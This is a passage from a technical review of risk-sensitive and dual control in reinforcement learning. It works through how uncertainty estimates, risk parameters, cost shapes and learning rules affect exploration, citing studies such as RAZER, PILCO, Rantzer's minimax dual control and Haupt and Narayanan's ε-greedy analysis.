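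Vlastelica and colleagues tested RAZER in four simulated environments, with PETS as the only baseline. In BridgeMaze, a cube must cross lava by one of three bridges. The upper bridge is the longest but has walls, the lower one is shorter but has no walls, and the middle one is the shortest but is exposed to random gusts from the side. In Noisy-HalfCheetah, a running robot is subject to random disturbances above a certain speed. In Noisy-FetchPickAndPlace, a robot arm must move a box across a table, but its grip is unreliable over part of the table. In Solo8-LeanOverObject, a four-legged robot must lean forward over a fragile object without touching it.

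Only BridgeMaze tests the exploration bonus. PETS found a route over the lower bridge and kept to it, so its model learned little about the rest of the maze. RAZER also found the lower route, and it visited more of the maze as the weight on the bonus increased. This measures coverage, not held-out error. Vlastelica and colleagues say the controller must separate the two uncertainties to avoid getting stuck at the windy bridge. That follows from the argument about noise, but the comparison doesn't show a controller getting stuck there, because PETS has no exploration bonus.

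PETS and RAZER received the same model, trained on data that RAZER had collected with its bonus, and made 50 attempts at the maze. PETS sometimes tried the windy bridge and reached the goal in 58 per cent of its attempts. Increasing the weight on the noise penalty raised RAZER's success rate to as much as 96 per cent, but at still higher weights RAZER moved so slowly that its reward fell.

Since the model was the same, the difference must come from planning, but risk aversion may not explain all of it. PETS estimates the expected cost from a limited number of particles, so the estimate misses a danger unless at least one particle happens to fail. RAZER takes the noise directly from the networks' outputs. Some of its advantage may therefore come from detecting dangers that a risk-neutral planner with more particles would also have avoided.

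In the box-moving task, RAZER slid the box along the table and lifted it only where the grip was reliable. It dropped the box in fewer than 20 per cent of runs, even with considerable noise. The running robot gained higher returns sooner with the noise penalty than without it, and rarely broke a limit on its height. The four-legged robot almost always avoided the object, though it moved slightly less accurately. However, in the box-moving and four-legged robot tasks, the planner used noisy copies of the true simulator instead of a learned model. These two results therefore show how a planner can use a good estimate of noise, but they do not test whether an ensemble can provide one.

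### How well an ensemble separates the two

*Position* (2025) argues that no method can split the two uncertainties exactly. It also notes, as Chua and colleagues do, that noise estimates are unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. If a controller penalises noise and its networks overestimate the noise in a region they have not seen, the penalty keeps the controller away, so the estimate stays wrong. If they underestimate it, the penalty may be too small to keep the controller out of a dangerous region.

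The two estimates also often rise and fall together. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark of image classifiers in which the rank correlation between the two was at least 0.88 on one standard data set. A controller that penalizes one estimate and gives a bonus for the other would then largely be adding and subtracting the same quantity.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, point out that some correlation between the two estimates is correct, because noise slows learning, as in the scalar system, and so the true quantities can be correlated too. They took the inputs of 13 real data sets and generated the outputs from known distributions of functions with known noise, so they could calculate both uncertainties. The true epistemic variance and the true noise had an average rank correlation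 of 0.42. For a standard ensemble of neural networks, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.36, so by this measure the estimates were not more correlated than they should be.

The estimates can still be inaccurate. Across the 17 methods in the test, the rank correlation with the truth ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for noise and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty here includes errors caused by a method's own wrong assumptions, and most methods missed these. Rank correlation also measures only whether the estimates are in the right order. RAZER adds its penalty and bonus to a cost, so their sizes must be right too, unless an engineer corrects for them through the weights. The test also used data sets that were fixed in advance, whereas a controller chooses its own data.

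In classification, the usual split counts the average entropy of the networks' predictions as noise and the rest of the total entropy as epistemic uncertainty. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small ensemble cannot produce every combination of the two. Suppose four of five networks are certain that an image shows a cat, and the fifth gives a dog a probability of 1%. The only uncertainty comes from the fifth network's dissent, but the split counts 0.0112 nats as noise and 0.0032 as epistemic. With two classes, no other set of five predictions with the same total uncertainty has a smaller noise part. The impossible combinations all have estimated noise below log(2)/N for N networks, or about 0.14 for five, so a larger ensemble reduces the problem.

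RAZER does not have this limit because it compares variances of continuous predictions. Five networks can each predict almost no noise while their predictions differ by any amount.

RAZER would have a more serious problem if the disagreement between its networks failed to shrink, because its bonus stops attracting the controller to a noisy place only if their predictions about that place converge. In experiments by Charpentier and colleagues, the ensemble's epistemic estimates did not settle during training, and only one of the four methods produced estimates that fell. Those networks predicted future rewards, whose training targets change as the agent learns, so an ensemble that predicts the next state may do better.

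### Aversion that fades as data accumulate

As a controller learns, its aversion to epistemic uncertainty should weaken along with the uncertainty, while its aversion to noise remains. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) calculate how fast the aversion to epistemic uncertainty weakens. Their controller holds a belief over transition probabilities and evaluates each action by the CVaR of its expected reward across the candidate models, for instance the average over the worst 20 per cent of them. It repeats this calculation at every future step.

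For large amounts of data, the resulting values are provably too pessimistic on average, by an amount proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of observed transitions. A hundred times as much data cuts this bias to a tenth. The bias also contains a factor that grows with risk aversion, from 0.8 when the controller considers the worst half of the models to 1.4 for the worst fifth and 2.7 for the worst hundredth.

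A third coin, which costs 20 with an unknown probability p and otherwise nothing, shows where the square root comes from. After n tosses, half of which cost 20, the standard deviation of the belief about p is about 0.5/√n, so the standard deviation of the expected cost is about 10/√n. Averaged over the worst fifth of the candidate models, the expected cost is about 10 + 14/√n, which is 11.4 after 100 tosses and 10.14 after 10,000. Under the per-model exponential objective with σ = 0.1, the excess over 10 depends on the variance instead and is only about 5/n, or 0.05 after 100 tosses. Under the per-outcome objective, the next toss scores 14.3 however often the controller has tossed the coin, because the outcome of each toss is still random.

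Wang and Zhou tested the approach on Frozen Lake, a simulated game in which a player crosses slippery ice to reach a goal and may fall into holes. The player does not know the probability of climbing out of a hole at each attempt, which Wang and Zhou varied. When it was 0.1, the policy based on the worst one per cent of models had the lowest regret of the four risk levels they tried. When it was 0.6 or 0.8, the policy based on the worst 20 per cent had the lowest regret. At these higher probabilities, holes are less harmful, and a player who falls into one also learns how easy it is to escape. In a separate test with ten actions of unknown reward, a policy based on the worst tenth of models had the lowest regret early on and the highest at the end.

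In these experiments, the risk level also changes how many randomly drawn models the controller uses to approximate the belief, from two for the worst half to a hundred for the worst hundredth. Drawing fewer models makes its choices more random, which is a form of exploration. Three of the four risk levels beat Thompson sampling, a risk-neutral method that draws a single model, but part of their advantage may come from making less random choices.

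The proof that pessimism fades also requires the number of observations of the actions that the policy takes to grow in proportion to all the data. A controller that avoids an action collects no data on it, so its aversion persists. Wang and Zhou recognise that always following the best risk-averse policy would leave too little exploration, which is one reason for drawing models at random. To prove a limit on regret for the general problem, they also add a bonus for actions with few observations, a device from optimistic exploration algorithms. Without something to make it explore, the controller with σ = 0.1 that refused to test the fixed coin would still rate it at 14.3 after a million steps, even if the coin had cost nothing all along.

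## Whether caution makes a controller learn less

A common argument holds that a risk-averse controller ends up with a worse model than a bold one. It has four steps:

1. A risk-averse controller avoids actions whose effects are uncertain.
2. Those actions are the informative ones.
3. A learned model improves only where there are data.
4. So a risk-averse controller learns a worse model.

In the scalar system of the first section, next state = x + b·u + w, uncertainty about b adds u²P to the variance of the next state, and the same u² determines how much the controller learns about b. This makes the first two steps look almost self-evident, but the size of u depends on more than the controller's attitude to risk.

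### Caution without risk aversion

Let x = b̂ = P = W = 1, and let the cost be the square of the next state. The controller acts once. A certainty-equivalent controller assumes that b is exactly 1 and chooses u = −1, which would bring the state to zero if there were no noise.

A risk-neutral controller minimises the expected cost, which is the squared mean of the next state plus its variance:

(x + b̂u)² + u²P + W

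Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = −b̂x/(b̂² + P)

which is −0.5 here. The expected cost of this action is 1.5. The certainty-equivalent action has an expected cost of 2, which is no better than doing nothing, because it adds as much variance as it removes from the squared mean.

The risk-neutral controller is therefore cautious even though σ is zero, since it halves its action because the effect is uncertain. Spread in the cost doesn't affect its choice, but spread in the state does, because a squared cost makes that spread raise the expected cost. The cautious action also teaches the controller less, lowering the variance of b from 1 to 0.8, while the certainty-equivalent action lowers it to 0.5. Risk aversion can't explain why the cautious controller has the worse model, because neither controller is risk-averse.

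Caution also grows with uncertainty. With P = 4, the best action shrinks to −0.2, so the controller collects the least information when it needs it most. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon. Klenske and Hennig write that, when the uncertainty is large, such a system will "never learn or act". In the scalar example it does learn, but extremely slowly. If P = 100, b̂ stays at 1 and every step starts from x = 1, the cautious controller needs more than 50 steps to halve the variance. A single certainty-equivalent action would reduce the variance from 100 to 0.99.

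### How much the risk parameter changes

Under the exponential criterion the calculation is only slightly longer. The next state is Gaussian with mean m = 1 + u and variance v = 1 + u², and the criterion equals

m²/(1 − 2σv) − log(1 − 2σv)/(2σ)

The best action is about −0.45 at σ = 0.2 and −0.52 at σ = −0.2. This order matches the four-step argument, but the effect is small. The remaining variance is 0.83 for the risk-averse controller, 0.80 for the neutral one and 0.79 for the risk-seeking one. Going from certainty equivalence to expected cost changed the action by 0.5, roughly ten times as much as going from expected cost to σ = 0.2.

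Stronger aversion has a much larger effect. At σ = 0.4, the best action is only −0.20 and the variance stays at 0.96. The criterion is infinite when 2σv is 1 or more, which at σ = 0.4 rules out every action of size 0.5 or more, including the one a neutral controller would take. As σ approaches 0.5, the best action shrinks to zero.

Risk-seeking has no matching effect. However negative σ becomes, the best action never goes beyond −0.544, so the variance never falls below 0.77. A very negative σ makes the controller maximise the probability of landing almost exactly on zero, and a more extreme action doesn't raise that probability. In this example, a risk-seeking controller that looks one step ahead learns barely more than a neutral one and less than one that ignores its uncertainty.

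The order can even reverse. With a control cost of u², as in the one-step example used for Jacobson's result, and a controller that already knows b fairly well (P = 0.1), the best action is −0.63 for the risk-averse controller (σ = 0.25), −0.48 for the risk-neutral one (σ = 0) and −0.39 for the risk-seeking one (σ = −0.25). The risk-averse controller again acts most strongly, to limit the effect of the noise w, and here it also learns most. With P = 4, the uncertainty about b dominates, and the risk-averse controller acts more weakly (−0.11) than the risk-neutral one (−0.17). The first step of the argument therefore holds only when the uncertainty that the action adds outweighs the uncertainty that it helps the controller to withstand.

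### When the controller plans ahead

The objectives of all these controllers include only the next cost, so a better model has no value under them. Suppose instead that ten more episodes follow, each a single step from x = 1, and that the controller can use in them what it learned in the first episode.

If the estimate stays at b̂ = 1 and the remaining variance is P′, the lowest expected cost of a later episode is 1 + P′/(1 + P′). Since P′ = 1/(1 + u²), the expected cost of all eleven episodes is

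(1 + u)² + u² + 1 + 10·(1 + 1/(2 + u²))

The minimum is at u ≈ −1.05. This raises the cost of the first episode from 1.50 to 2.10 but lowers the cost of each later one by 0.12. The risk-neutral controller's action has grown from half the certainty-equivalent action to slightly more than all of it. The increase is probing, and the controller's attitude to risk has not changed.

This calculation ignores what the controller learns in later episodes and holds b̂ fixed, although the first measurement will change it. If the new estimate is close to zero, the controller estimates that its actions have little effect and cannot make much use of its better knowledge. Averaging over the possible new estimates weakens the best first action to about −0.88.

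A far-sighted risk-averse controller also benefits from learning, because uncertainty about b makes every later cost more variable. At σ = 0.2, knowing b exactly would lower the score of each later episode by 0.95, compared with 0.50 for the neutral controller and 0.34 for the seeking controller at σ = −0.2. However, probing also worsens the averse controller's immediate score more. Choosing u = −1 in the first episode, instead of the best one-step action, raises that episode's score by 1.80 for the averse controller, 0.50 for the neutral one and 0.29 for the seeking one.

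The table shows how these effects balance. It keeps b̂ fixed and adds up the scores of the separate episodes. This probably understates what the averse controller gains from learning, because an error in b affects all the episodes together.

| Controller | Action, one episode | Variance left | First action, ten more episodes | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent | −1 | 0.50 | −1 | 0.50 |
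| Risk-averse, σ = 0.2 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.85 | 0.58 |
| Risk-neutral | −0.50 | 0.80 | −1.05 | 0.48 |
| Risk-seeking, σ = −0.2 | −0.52 | 0.79 | −1.17 | 0.42 |

The risk-averse controller still learns less than the others that plan equally far ahead. But it learns far more than a risk-seeking controller that plans only one step ahead, so here the planning horizon matters more than the sign of σ.

Some risk-averse controllers avoid informative actions even when they plan ahead. At σ = 0.4, actions of size 0.5 or more still have an infinite score, so the controller never takes one, however many episodes follow. The controller in the previous section that did not test the fixed coin is another example.

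### Feldbaum's dual control

A. A. Feldbaum introduced the term dual control in 1960 for problems of this type. As *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) explains, he observed that a controller of an uncertain process must both direct the state towards its goal and disturb the process enough to learn what it is controlling. These two tasks interact only if the controller's past actions affect how uncertain its estimates are, an influence control theorists call the dual effect.

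In principle, the solution is to treat the controller's knowledge as part of the state. In the scalar system, the extended state is (x, b̂, P). Each action changes all three numbers, and dynamic programming works backwards from the last step to find the action with the lowest expected total cost. No separate bonus for exploration is needed, because the calculation already includes the value of a smaller P.

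Two steps are enough to show why this is rarely possible in practice. After the first step, the lowest expected cost of the second one is

P₁x₁²/(b̂₁² + P₁) + W

where x₁, b̂₁ and P₁ are the new state, estimate and variance. Both x₁ and b̂₁ depend on the noisy measurement, so the controller has to average a ratio of two polynomials over a Gaussian distribution. Klenske and Hennig point out that this average has no closed formula, and that the degree of the polynomials grows with the number of steps.

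A computer can approximate the averages on a grid, but the grid soon becomes too large. A linear system with three states and two inputs has 15 unknown parameters. Its extended state consists of the 3 states, the 15 estimates and, in the most convenient case, 15 numbers for the uncertainty. With ten grid points for each of these 33 numbers, the grid has 10³³ points.

Theory for unbounded problems is also incomplete. *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson, 2026) studies a simpler case in which each measurement is a linear function of the action plus noise, and no physical state carries over between steps. It proves that the optimal cost is the only solution of the dynamic programming equation within a suitable class of functions, and that standard algorithms converge to it. The proof replaces the Gaussian surprise in each measurement with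 a random variable that has countably many values and the same mean and variance. The paper leaves open how close the resulting policies are to those of the original problem.

Their proof relies on an identity that also explains the correction from −1.05 to −0.88. In the scalar notation, the expected value of b̂² + P stays the same whatever the controller does. When u = −1 lowers P from 1 to 0.5, the expected value of b̂² therefore rises from 1 to 1.5. The estimate moves as the controller learns about b, and a calculation that holds b̂ fixed leaves out that movement.

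### Klenske and Hennig's approximation

Klenske and Hennig revived a method from 1973 that makes dual control tractable by simplifying how the controller predicts the future. The controller first plans a trajectory as if its current estimates were exact. It then approximates the extra cost of deviations from this trajectory with a quadratic function. Part of this cost comes from the uncertainty about the parameters that would remain after each action. The controller repeats the calculation for different values of the current action and applies the best one. The method assumes that future measurements will, on average, leave the estimates unchanged.

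They compared it with certainty equivalence and with a controller that adds the remaining parameter variance to the certainty-equivalent cost, as a bonus for exploration. A fourth controller was given the true parameters. The table gives the average cost over 50 simulated runs.

| Task | Parameters known | Certainty equivalence | Exploration bonus | Approximate dual control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
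| Scalar system, two steps | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Cart, with a period of no cost | 1.75 | 2.49 | 2.64 | 1.96 |
| Cart, with an irrelevant unknown | 7.15 | 15.72 | 20.88 | 14.33 |
| Cart, with a model that allows drift | 0.66 | 1.76 | 84.91 | 1.62 |

In the first cart task, a cart on an uneven track must hold its position precisely for a few steps. Its position then doesn't matter for a while, and afterwards it must follow a demanding path. The certainty-equivalent controller learned only by accident and started the path with a poor model. The controller with the bonus explored from the beginning, when position errors were heavily penalized. The dual controller waited until position didn't matter and then explored aggressively.

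The second cart task has two unknown slopes, but the path crosses only one of them. The bonus controller could not distinguish the slope that mattered from the other and sometimes explored the wrong one. In the last task, the model allows the parameters to drift, so uncertainty about them grows again after the controller has learned them. The bonus controller kept exploring to reduce this uncertainty, even for a slope that no longer mattered, and incurred an enormous control cost.

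The advantage over certainty equivalence is clear only in the first cart task. In the others it is small compared with the spread between runs, although all the controllers faced the same random seeds, which makes the comparison somewhat stronger than the spread suggests. The experiments are evidence that planning exploration helps, but they do not include a cautious one-step controller or vary σ, so they do not measure what a controller loses by being risk-averse.

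### Pessimistic controllers that explore

*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) shows that aversion to uncertainty does not always suppress exploration, even in a controller that plans for the worst case. The controller faces an opponent who chooses both the disturbances and the unknown effect of the input, within given limits. The system may be unstable, and it may be unknown whether a positive input pushes the state up or down.

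Doing nothing is dangerous in an unstable system because the state grows by itself. Any fixed push is also dangerous, because the opponent can choose the sign that makes it harmful. A random push with mean zero does no harm on average under either sign, and it can still be large enough for the controller to learn which sign is correct. Rantzer's policy therefore adds randomness to the input when it has too little data, and becomes an ordinary certainty-equivalent controller once it has enough. He proves that the expected total cost stays below a fixed multiple of the total squared disturbance.

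In his simulation of an unstable system with two states, the controller does nothing for three steps because exploring is not yet worthwhile in that region. It then randomises its input for one step and quickly learns the parameters. This is one run, and the proof covers single-input systems whose behaviour without input is known. An earlier exact solution, in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025), needed stronger assumptions, namely that there is no control cost and that the input's effect is known except for its sign.

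*Robust exploration in linear quadratic reinforcement learning* (Umenberger, Schön and colleagues, 2019) applies pessimism to linear systems in which all the parameters are unknown. The controller averages over the noise but assumes the worst parameters within a region that contains the true ones with high probability, so it is averse to uncertainty about the parameters and neutral towards noise. Its input is a linear function of the state plus random excitation, whose size and direction it chooses. It values exploration by predicting how much the region will shrink as data arrive. Like the ten-episode calculation above, this prediction holds the parameter estimates fixed.

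In 100 simulated trials of 1,000 steps each, this controller was compared with two others that were just as pessimistic. One never explored deliberately. The other added as much random excitation as it could without exceeding the first controller's predicted worst-case cost for the current interval. The controller without deliberate exploration often had the lowest cost early on, but the one that planned its exploration had the lowest total cost. Planned exploration also did better than random exploration in a smaller test of five trials, which used a real motor connected to a simulated system.

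The most useful result for the four-step argument is that the planned controller had lower costs than the one that explored at random, even though it gathered less information by the measure that Umenberger and colleagues used. It gathered more information than the controller that never explored, and had lower costs than that one too. A controller can therefore have a less certain model and still perform better, if its remaining uncertainty is about parameters that hardly affect the task.

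Planning for the worst case can be needlessly conservative when the true system is typical. The controller in *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (Umenberger and Schön, 2019) therefore plans for the most likely model, but uses only policies that would keep every plausible model stable. This is certainty equivalence with a safety margin, so "optimistic" in the title does not mean planning for the most favourable model. The controller follows one policy while exploring, updates its model, and then follows a second policy for the rest of the time. It chooses the first policy partly to collect data that the second will need.

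A simulation with two states, repeated 1,000 times, compared three controllers: one that planned its exploration, one that explored randomly, and one that did not explore deliberately. The random exploration was tuned to cost as much as the planned exploration during the first period. It gave slightly better control in the second period than no deliberate exploration, but not by enough to make up for the cost of exploring. Planned exploration had the lowest total cost. All three controllers planned for the same most likely model, so the difference again comes from how they explored. Neither of these two studies compares a pessimistic planner with one that uses the most likely model, so they cannot show how pessimism itself affects cost.

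### Which data improve which model

Uncertainty about an action's effect is a poor guide to how much the controller can learn from it, although the second step of the argument relies on uncertain actions being informative. One reason, given in the previous section, is that the uncertainty may be noise. Another is that in systems with several unknowns, two inputs of the same strength can yield very different amounts of information.

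Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential learning and control*, compare optimised and random inputs on a chain of four states. The input acts directly only on the last state and reaches the first through the other three, which makes the first hard to excite. Their optimised input is a sum of sine waves at ten frequencies, with amplitudes chosen by an optimiser. They ran ten trials at each of five levels of initial uncertainty. Random inputs with the same total energy over 100 steps excited the first state only about a tenth as much, and the amount varied widely between trials. A cautious controller that chooses its signals well could therefore learn as much about that state as a less cautious one that uses several times the energy on random inputs.

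The third step, that a model improves only where there are data, depends on the kind of model. In the scalar system, b is the same for every action, so a measurement at u = −0.5 also improves the prediction for u = 5. A cautious controller learns slowly, but its predictions improve even for actions it avoids. This assumes that the effect of the input is linear.

A Gaussian process with the usual kernel makes a weaker assumption and generalises less. With s = η = 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, one measurement lowers the variance at that input from 1 to 0.09. At a distance of 1 the variance is still 0.67, and at a distance of 3 it has hardly changed. A controller that uses such a model and stays in one region therefore learns almost nothing about distant regions, however long it runs. This harms the controller only if its task will ever take it to those regions.

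Even with well-chosen data, a better model brings only part of the possible improvement in control. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues also calculated the performance their controller can guarantee before it starts to explore. Performance here is the typical size of the state relative to the noise, so lower is better. A controller that knew the system exactly would achieve 2.65, and a robust controller that never explored could guarantee 3.05. More exploration energy improved the guarantee, but even unlimited energy lowered it only to about 2.85, half of the possible gain.

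They attribute part of the remaining gap to their design method, which uses a single stability proof for all the models the controller might still face. A second weakness is that the guarantee's statistical bounds strictly hold only as the exploration period becomes infinitely long, while the example uses 100 steps. However, the final controller is a formula that contains the future estimates, so the designers can account for changes in them before the first measurement arrives instead of assuming that they stay fixed.

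## Risk attitudes that arise without being chosen

A controller with σ = 0 gives no weight to the spread of its cost, but it can still avoid or seek uncertainty about the state. As the previous section showed, a controller that minimises expected squared cost weakens actions whose effects are uncertain. With a differently shaped cost, the same neutral objective can make a controller seek uncertainty. The learning rule and the planner can also introduce a risk attitude, even if the designer never considered risk.

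### A cost that levels off

PILCO, the robot-learning method mentioned in the first section, minimises expected cost. Its cost depends on the distance d between the state and the target:

1 − exp(−d²/(2c²))

The designer sets the width c. Near the target, the cost rises with the square of the distance, and beyond about three widths it stays close to 1. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* gives a practical reason for not using the usual squared cost. The squared cost depends mostly on the worst deviation along a predicted trajectory, which makes the gradients that guide the policy search less useful early in learning, when predictions are very uncertain.

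Suppose the state is a single number, and the controller's prediction of it is a Gaussian with variance s² whose mean lies at distance m from the target. The expected cost is then

1 − c/√(c² + s²) · exp(−m²/(2(c² + s²)))

With v = c² + s², the logarithm of the subtracted term is log c − ½·log v − m²/(2v), and its derivative with respect to v is (m² − v)/(2v²). More uncertainty therefore lowers the expected cost exactly when m² exceeds c² + s².

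With c = 1 and m = 3, the expected cost falls from 0.99 at s = 0.1 to 0.82 at s = 2, reaches its minimum of 0.80 at s ≈ 2.8, and then rises. With m = 0, it instead rises from 0.005 at s = 0.1 to 0.55 at s = 2. Far from the target, a narrow prediction means an almost certain cost of about 1. A wide prediction includes some chance of landing near the target, and landing even further away adds little to the cost.

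Early in learning, most of the predicted spread comes from the model's uncertainty. A policy far from the target therefore steers toward states that the model predicts poorly, and the data it collects there improve the model. Near the target, it keeps to trajectories that the model can predict. This exploration requires no bonus and no calculation of how useful the data will be later.

The effect can be large. In the scalar system, next state = x + b·u + w, let the target be zero, x = 3, P = W = 1 and b̂ = 0, so that under the controller's belief its action is equally likely to push the state in either direction. With a squared cost, the expected cost is 9 + u² + 1, so the best action is zero and the controller learns nothing about b. With PILCO's cost and c = 1, the best action satisfies c² + s² = m², or 2 + u² = 9, which gives u = ±2.65. One such step lowers the variance of b from 1 to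 1/8. From x = 1, however, the best action is zero under PILCO's cost too, because m² = 1 is less than c² + W = 2.

For a single step, PILCO's objective is equivalent to the exponential criterion with a particular value of σ. Minimising the average of 1 − exp(−d²/(2c²)) means maximising the average of exp(−d²/(2c²)), as the exponential criterion does when the cost is d² and σ = −1/(2c²). A risk-neutral controller with PILCO's cost therefore chooses the same action as a risk-seeking controller with a squared cost, and which label is right depends on which cost one regards as the true one. Over longer horizons the two controllers can differ, because PILCO adds up the expected costs of the steps, while the exponential criterion sums the squared costs and takes the exponential before averaging.

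Because the formula contains only the total variance, a controller far from the target can seek out variance caused by noise as readily as variance caused by its lack of knowledge, which is the problem described earlier.

In a simulated task where a cart had to swing a pendulum upright and balance it, PILCO's average success rate was 94.52 per cent. The rate fell to zero when the researchers kept the model's mean predictions but discarded its uncertainty. This doesn't prove that losing the built-in exploration caused the failure, because discarding the uncertainty also flattens the slope of the expected cost, which the policy search follows. The pendulum's tip starts about four times the cost function's width from its target. When the predicted mean is that far away, the expected cost changes about fifty times faster with the mean if the prediction's standard deviation is twice the width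 than if it is a tenth of the width. The paper that reports the result attributes the failure to vanishing gradients.

Adding a term to the cost can change the risk attitude again. In related experiments that penalised collisions with obstacles, the policy kept away from the obstacles while the model was still uncertain and never hit one, even during training. If the penalty is a Gaussian bump around the obstacle, the formula above applies with its sign reversed, so far enough from the obstacle, more uncertainty raises the expected penalty. The same controller can therefore seek uncertainty in one place and avoid it in another, even though σ is zero throughout.

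### The hot stove effect

The way a learner collects its data can have a similar effect. Suppose a learner that does not know the odds faces the earlier choice between a sure cost of 10 and a gamble that costs 0 or 20 with equal probability. It tries the gamble once, then always picks the option with the lower average cost so far, staying with the gamble if there is a tie. If the first toss costs 20, the learner switches to the sure cost and never collects the data that would correct its estimate. If the first toss costs 0, it keeps gambling, and further tosses correct the error.

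The learner continues only as long as the 20s do not outnumber the 0s. The difference between the two counts is a random walk, so the 20s eventually outnumber the 0s and the learner quits. Half of learners quit after the first toss, about 8 per cent are still gambling after 100 tosses, and 0.8 per cent after 10,000. Their final estimates of the gamble's cost average 15.7, compared with a true average of 10. If the gamble costs 0 with probability 0.6, its average cost is 8, but two thirds of the learners still abandon it for good.

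Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They argue that people and organisations can appear averse to risk and novelty because they repeat whatever has worked so far. Slower, less precise or more forgetful learning reduces this bias, but the learner also persists longer with options that really are bad. For example, a learner that tosses the coin 100 times before judging the gamble wrongly abandons it in only about 3.5 per cent of cases. But if the gamble's average cost were 12, those 100 tosses would cost 200 more on average than the sure option.

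*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the bias remains even if the learner samples a disliked option less often instead of dropping it. Controllers can behave this way too. Suppose a certainty-equivalent controller minimizes u² plus the square of the next state, starts each step from x = 1, and has an estimate b̂ of its input's effect b, which is truly 1. Its action is −b̂/(b̂² + 1), which is −0.41 if b̂ = 1.9 and −0.10 if b̂ = 0.1. Both estimates are wrong by 0.9, but the overestimate yields 17 times as much information per step. A controller that underestimates the effect of its input hardly uses that input, so the error persists.

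### Why occasional random choices do not remove the bias

An ε-greedy learner chooses an option at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one that has done best so far, so it never abandons an option completely. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, show that the learner still comes to prefer the less variable of two options with the same average payoff. In their basic example, one lever always pays 0 and the other pays 1 or −1 with equal probability, which is the gamble above on a different scale.

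Their theorem shows that the probability of choosing a fixed payoff approaches 1, even if other options pay just as much on average. It assumes that ε shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite. It also assumes that no option pays more on average than the fixed one, and that the other options' payoffs have symmetric, continuous distributions (payoffs of 1 and −1 also qualify).

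The proof tracks the running total of the risky lever's payoffs. When the total is above zero, the learner pulls that lever with probability 1 − ε/2, so the total changes at almost every step. When the total is below zero, the probability is only ε/2, so the total rarely changes. A random walk spends most of its time where it moves slowly, so the total is below zero most of the time.

If ε stays at 0.1, the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. After many steps, the chance that the total is above zero is about √0.05/(√0.05 + √0.95), or 19 per cent, and the learner pulls the risky lever in about 22 per cent of steps instead of half. Less exploration makes the learner more risk-averse. With ε = 0.01, it pulls the risky lever in 7 per cent of steps.

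Haupt and Narayanan also ran simulations outside the theorem's conditions. When all the equally good options were noisy, the learner still preferred the least variable one, but not exclusively. In another test, the risky option paid a random amount between −1 and 1.2, which is better on average than the sure payoff of 0, but the learner favoured the sure payoff for a long time. In theory the learner eventually comes to favour the better option, because the number of random trials keeps growing.

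They propose two repairs. One divides each payoff by the square root of π, the probability with which the learner chose that option. The total then changes in only a fraction π of the steps, but the square of each change is 1/π times as large. These factors cancel, so the total moves equally fast above and below zero, and in the long run the learner chooses each option half the time. The proof covers two options that each have an average payoff of zero, one of which always yields exactly zero, and it requires ε to shrink more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of steps. In simulations, the repair did not work when ε shrank as 1/t or when there was a third option.

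Unbiased estimates do not guarantee risk-neutral behaviour. Dividing by π itself is the standard way to remove the bias, but it makes the learner risk-seeking. The walk then moves faster below zero than above it, and with ε = 0.1 the total is positive about 81 per cent of the time.

The other repair adds ρ·√(log t/N) to an option's average payoff, where t is the number of steps so far and N is the number of times the learner has tried that option. The bonus for a neglected option grows until the learner tries it again. After 1,000 steps and ten tries, it is 1.66 for ρ = 2, enough to make the learner retry an option that has yielded −1 every time. This optimism offsets the pessimism that comes from the data. Haupt and Narayanan prove that the bonus restores neutrality for any number of equally good options if ρ is large enough. In their simulations, ρ = 2 was sufficient and ρ = 0.02 was not.

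### Optimism in a regularisation term

Data-enabled predictive control (DeePC) plans directly from recorded trajectories of inputs and outputs, without first fitting a model. It builds new trajectories as weighted sums of the recorded ones. If the system is linear and noise-free, every such sum is a trajectory the system could follow. The planner looks for weights that reproduce the latest measurements and minimize the control objective over the steps that follow.

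When the recordings are noisy, the planner can combine their noise to predict favourable outputs that its planned inputs would not produce. Engineers therefore add a regularisation term, which is a penalty on the weights, scaled by a number λ_g. One common version penalises only the part of the weights that the latest measurements and the planned inputs do not determine.

Sasfi, Padoan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian behaviors and stochastic data-driven control*, analyse this version. They prove that, if there are no constraints on the outputs, the planner's solution also minimises

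J(u, y) + λ·(y − ŷ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(y − ŷ)

over both the inputs u and the outputs y. Here ŷ is the ordinary least-squares prediction for those inputs, Σ is the covariance of its error, and λ is proportional to λ_g. The planner therefore chooses the prediction error as well as the inputs. It picks an error that lowers the cost, and pays a penalty that grows as the error becomes less likely.

This is the same calculation as in the second section, where a helpful partner chooses the noise to minimise J + w²/(2|σ|W). Matching the penalties gives σ = −1/(2λ). With a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, this form of DeePC is thus equivalent to risk-seeking control, and its regularisation weight λ acts as a risk parameter. In the one-step example from that section, with W = 1, an action of −0.5x minimises the expected cost. Setting λ = 2 corresponds to σ = −0.25 and gives an action of −0.4x. Setting λ = 0.5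 gives −0.25x, which raises the part of the expected cost that depends on x to 25 per cent above its minimum.

Sasfi and colleagues conclude that the optimism does most harm when predictions are very uncertain or λ is small. It also doesn't help learning, because the formula treats the size of the prediction error as independent of the inputs, so the planner has no reason to choose informative ones. Removing this simplification would cause a different problem. Larger inputs make the outputs more uncertain, so the planner could choose them just to make a favourable output look plausible.

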